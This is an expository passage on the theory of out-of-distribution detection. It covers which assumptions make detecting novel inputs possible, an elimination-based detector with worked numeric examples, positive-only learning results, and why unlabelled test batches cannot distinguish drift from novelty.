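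Fang and colleagues' compatibility condition is stricter than this version of the conjecture, because it requires one rule to work for every novel distribution that might accompany the same familiar data. The published example doesn't meet this condition, since y could be anywhere in the gap. Always putting y in the middle fixes this, and the argument still works.

### Which assumptions are enough

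Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions to see which would make detection possible. The table summarises their results for data with two or more dimensions.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | impossible | impossible |
| A gap of known width | possible | possible if the familiar data have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, smooth familiar or novel density | possible | possible if the familiar data have a known maximum spread |
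| No overlap, convex familiar region | impossible | impossible |
| No overlap, convex familiar region, familiar data have a density | possible | impossible even with a known maximum spread |

Without a maximum spread, the familiar data could lie in any number of separate places. If there were a million, an algorithm that draws 1,000 samples would miss most of them.

A density is smooth in the required sense (Hölder continuous) if there is a limit on how quickly it can change. Suppose the novel density changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. It is zero wherever familiar data occur, so it is at most 0.1 within 0.1 of a familiar sample. Accepting inputs in a small area around each sample is then nearly safe, even though novel data may come arbitrarily close. This is one of the few positive results for cases where no gap separates novel from familiar data, but engineers have to know the limit.

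A region is convex if every point between any two of its points also belongs to it. On a line, the learner can accept every number between the smallest and largest samples. In two dimensions, accepting the polygon formed by the outermost samples fails if nearly all the familiar data lie on the rim of a disc. The polygon touches the rim only at its corners, so the rule flags almost every new point drawn from the familiar data. Requiring the familiar data to have a density rules this out, because the rim has no area and so its probability is zero.

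### Accepting only what can't be novel

Garov and Chaudhuri's main method works by elimination. It considers every pair that could have produced the familiar samples, and accepts an input only if none of those pairs has a novel distribution that could produce it. In symbols, the accepted set is

B(S) = the intersection of supp(D_out)ᶜ over all pairs D in the domain space with S ⊆ supp(D_in).

The support of a distribution, supp, is roughly the set of inputs it can produce, and the small c means everything outside that set.

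Suppose the familiar samples are 1, 2 and 5, and engineers know that novel inputs lie more than 0.5 from all familiar data. No novel input can then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, because every number in that range is within 0.5 of the sample at 1. The samples at 2 and 5 rule out novel inputs from 1.5 to 2.5 and from 4.5 to 5.5. The method accepts these ranges, which join up to give

0.5 to 2.5 and 4.5 to 5.5.

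The detector flags 3.4, which is 1.4 from the nearest sample. The input may well be familiar, but the samples don't rule out a pair with familiar data only at 1, 2 and 5 and novel data at 3.4.

If the assumption about the gap is true, the method never accepts a novel input, even after a single sample. But it also raises false alarms. If the familiar data are spread evenly from 0 to 6, the accepted ranges cover only half of them, so the method wrongly flags the other 50%. A fourth sample at 3.4 would add the range from 2.9 to 3.9 and reduce false alarms to 33%. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate on held-out familiar data and keep collecting samples until it is low enough.

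The method does not use categories. The samples have no labels, and the result is the same whether 1 and 2 belong to one class or two. This is a counterexample to the strong claim for any novelty separated from the familiar data by a known gap. It supports the weak claim, because the method compares each input with earlier samples using a distance and a margin.

Engineers can have reason to believe in such a gap without thinking of inputs as falling into kinds. If they know that every fault in a machine moves its temperature more than half a degree from any normal reading, they can detect new faults with a thermometer, without a list of faults. A defender of the strong claim could argue that engineers would believe in a gap only if they already thought of inputs as falling into kinds, and may often be right about photographs.

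Category labels don't affect the guarantee when a system also has to classify the familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if familiar and novel data don't overlap, engineers can train a detector without labels and an ordinary classifier with them, then run one after the other. They also think one could easily construct cases where labels provide information about the novel data that the unlabelled inputs don't. Labels may therefore make detection possible in some domain spaces, even though they aren't necessary in general.

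### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on the distance between familiar and novel features. It doesn't cover differences that aren't represented in the features, including those left out because of label blindness, since there is then no gap to detect.

The result also depends on how engineers record the data, as it does for density models. If they record the square of each number, the samples become 1, 4 and 25. With a margin of 0.5, the method accepts only values from 0.5 to 1.5, 3.5 to 4.5 and 24.5 to 25.5. An input of 1.5, which it accepted before, becomes 2.25 and is flagged. A margin that is right for one scale may be wrong for the other, and nothing in the familiar samples shows which scale to use.

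The choice of assumption matters just as much. An engineer who assumed the familiar region was convex would accept everything from 1 to 5, including 3.4. The three samples fit both assumptions equally well.

Familiar data can't reveal the width of the gap either. If novel inputs can come within 0.4 of familiar ones, a method with a margin of 0.5 may accept an input of 2.4 every time it appears. A smaller margin is safer but requires more samples. If the numbers on the line span at most 6 units, Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the range into 24 short intervals. About 3,000 samples then guarantee, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

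With ten features instead of one, and the same spread and margin, the proof uses about 6 billion billion regions and requires even more samples. Halving the margin multiplies the number of regions by 1,024. The proof guarantees that this many samples is enough, but real data may need far fewer because they usually fill only a small part of the available space. Image classifiers often have hundreds of features, so the calculation still gives engineers no usable sample size.

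### Learning what elephants are without seeing anything else

In 1984, Leslie Valiant remarked that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants, but perhaps not that of non-elephants. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learning from examples of one class alone. They note that detection is the same problem when the only question is whether an input is familiar. Their learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. The safest strategy is to accept an input only if every candidate that fits the samples accepts it. This strategy, which uses the same idea as Garov and Chaudhuri's method, never accepts a novel input.

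A detector trained only on familiar examples can fail by flagging too much. By a known theorem, a learner can succeed with such examples alone only if the rules formed by intersecting its candidate rules have a finite VC dimension. In two dimensions, rules with a flat boundary, like the one that separated bicycles from aeroplanes in Mahdavi and Carvalho's example, have a VC dimension of 3, so an algorithm can learn them from examples of both classes. But intersecting these rules produces polygons with any number of sides, whose VC dimension is infinite, so no algorithm can reliably learn the boundary from bicycles alone.

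Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that must also choose its rule from the original list. Suppose the list contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} for a whole number i of 3 or more. After many samples of both 1 and 2, the safest answer is {1, 2}, but that isn't on the list. A learner that always chose {1, 2, 3} would do badly whenever the novel input was 3. The learner can instead choose i at random from 1,000 numbers, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance of accepting any particular novel number.

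They prove that this kind of learning is possible exactly when the set of candidates has finite VC dimension and the learner can always spread its mistakes thinly in this way. Finite VC dimension alone isn't enough, even if the number of samples is allowed to depend on which candidate is correct.

The list of candidates is a prior standard, so these results fit the weak claim. It's less clear that the list counts as a scheme of categories, because each candidate is a guess about where the familiar class ends. The learner doesn't need to divide the familiar examples into kinds or have a class for anything else.

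### Whether unlabelled test inputs help

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest bringing the theory closer to practice by studying average performance instead of the worst possible pair, or by letting the detector use a batch of unlabelled inputs that it receives after training. A batch can help, for instance by showing how common novel inputs are, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on what a detector can learn from one.

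Suppose a detector's threshold originally flags 5% of familiar inputs, and months later it flags 14.5% of all inputs. The familiar data may have drifted, so that more of them score high. Or the familiar data may be unchanged and 10% of the inputs may be novel. Flagging all of the novel inputs and 5% of the other 90% gives 14.5%. If the novel inputs have the same range of scores as the strangest 5% of familiar ones, the two explanations predict the same unlabelled scores.

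Engineers who blame drift will raise the threshold until the detector again flags only 5% of inputs. If they are wrong, the detector will catch about 34% of the novel inputs instead of all of them. If they leave the threshold alone and the data have drifted, the false-alarm rate will stay at almost three times the intended 5%. They can't tell which explanation is right from unlabelled data, however much they collect, but they could find out by looking at a few of the flagged inputs.
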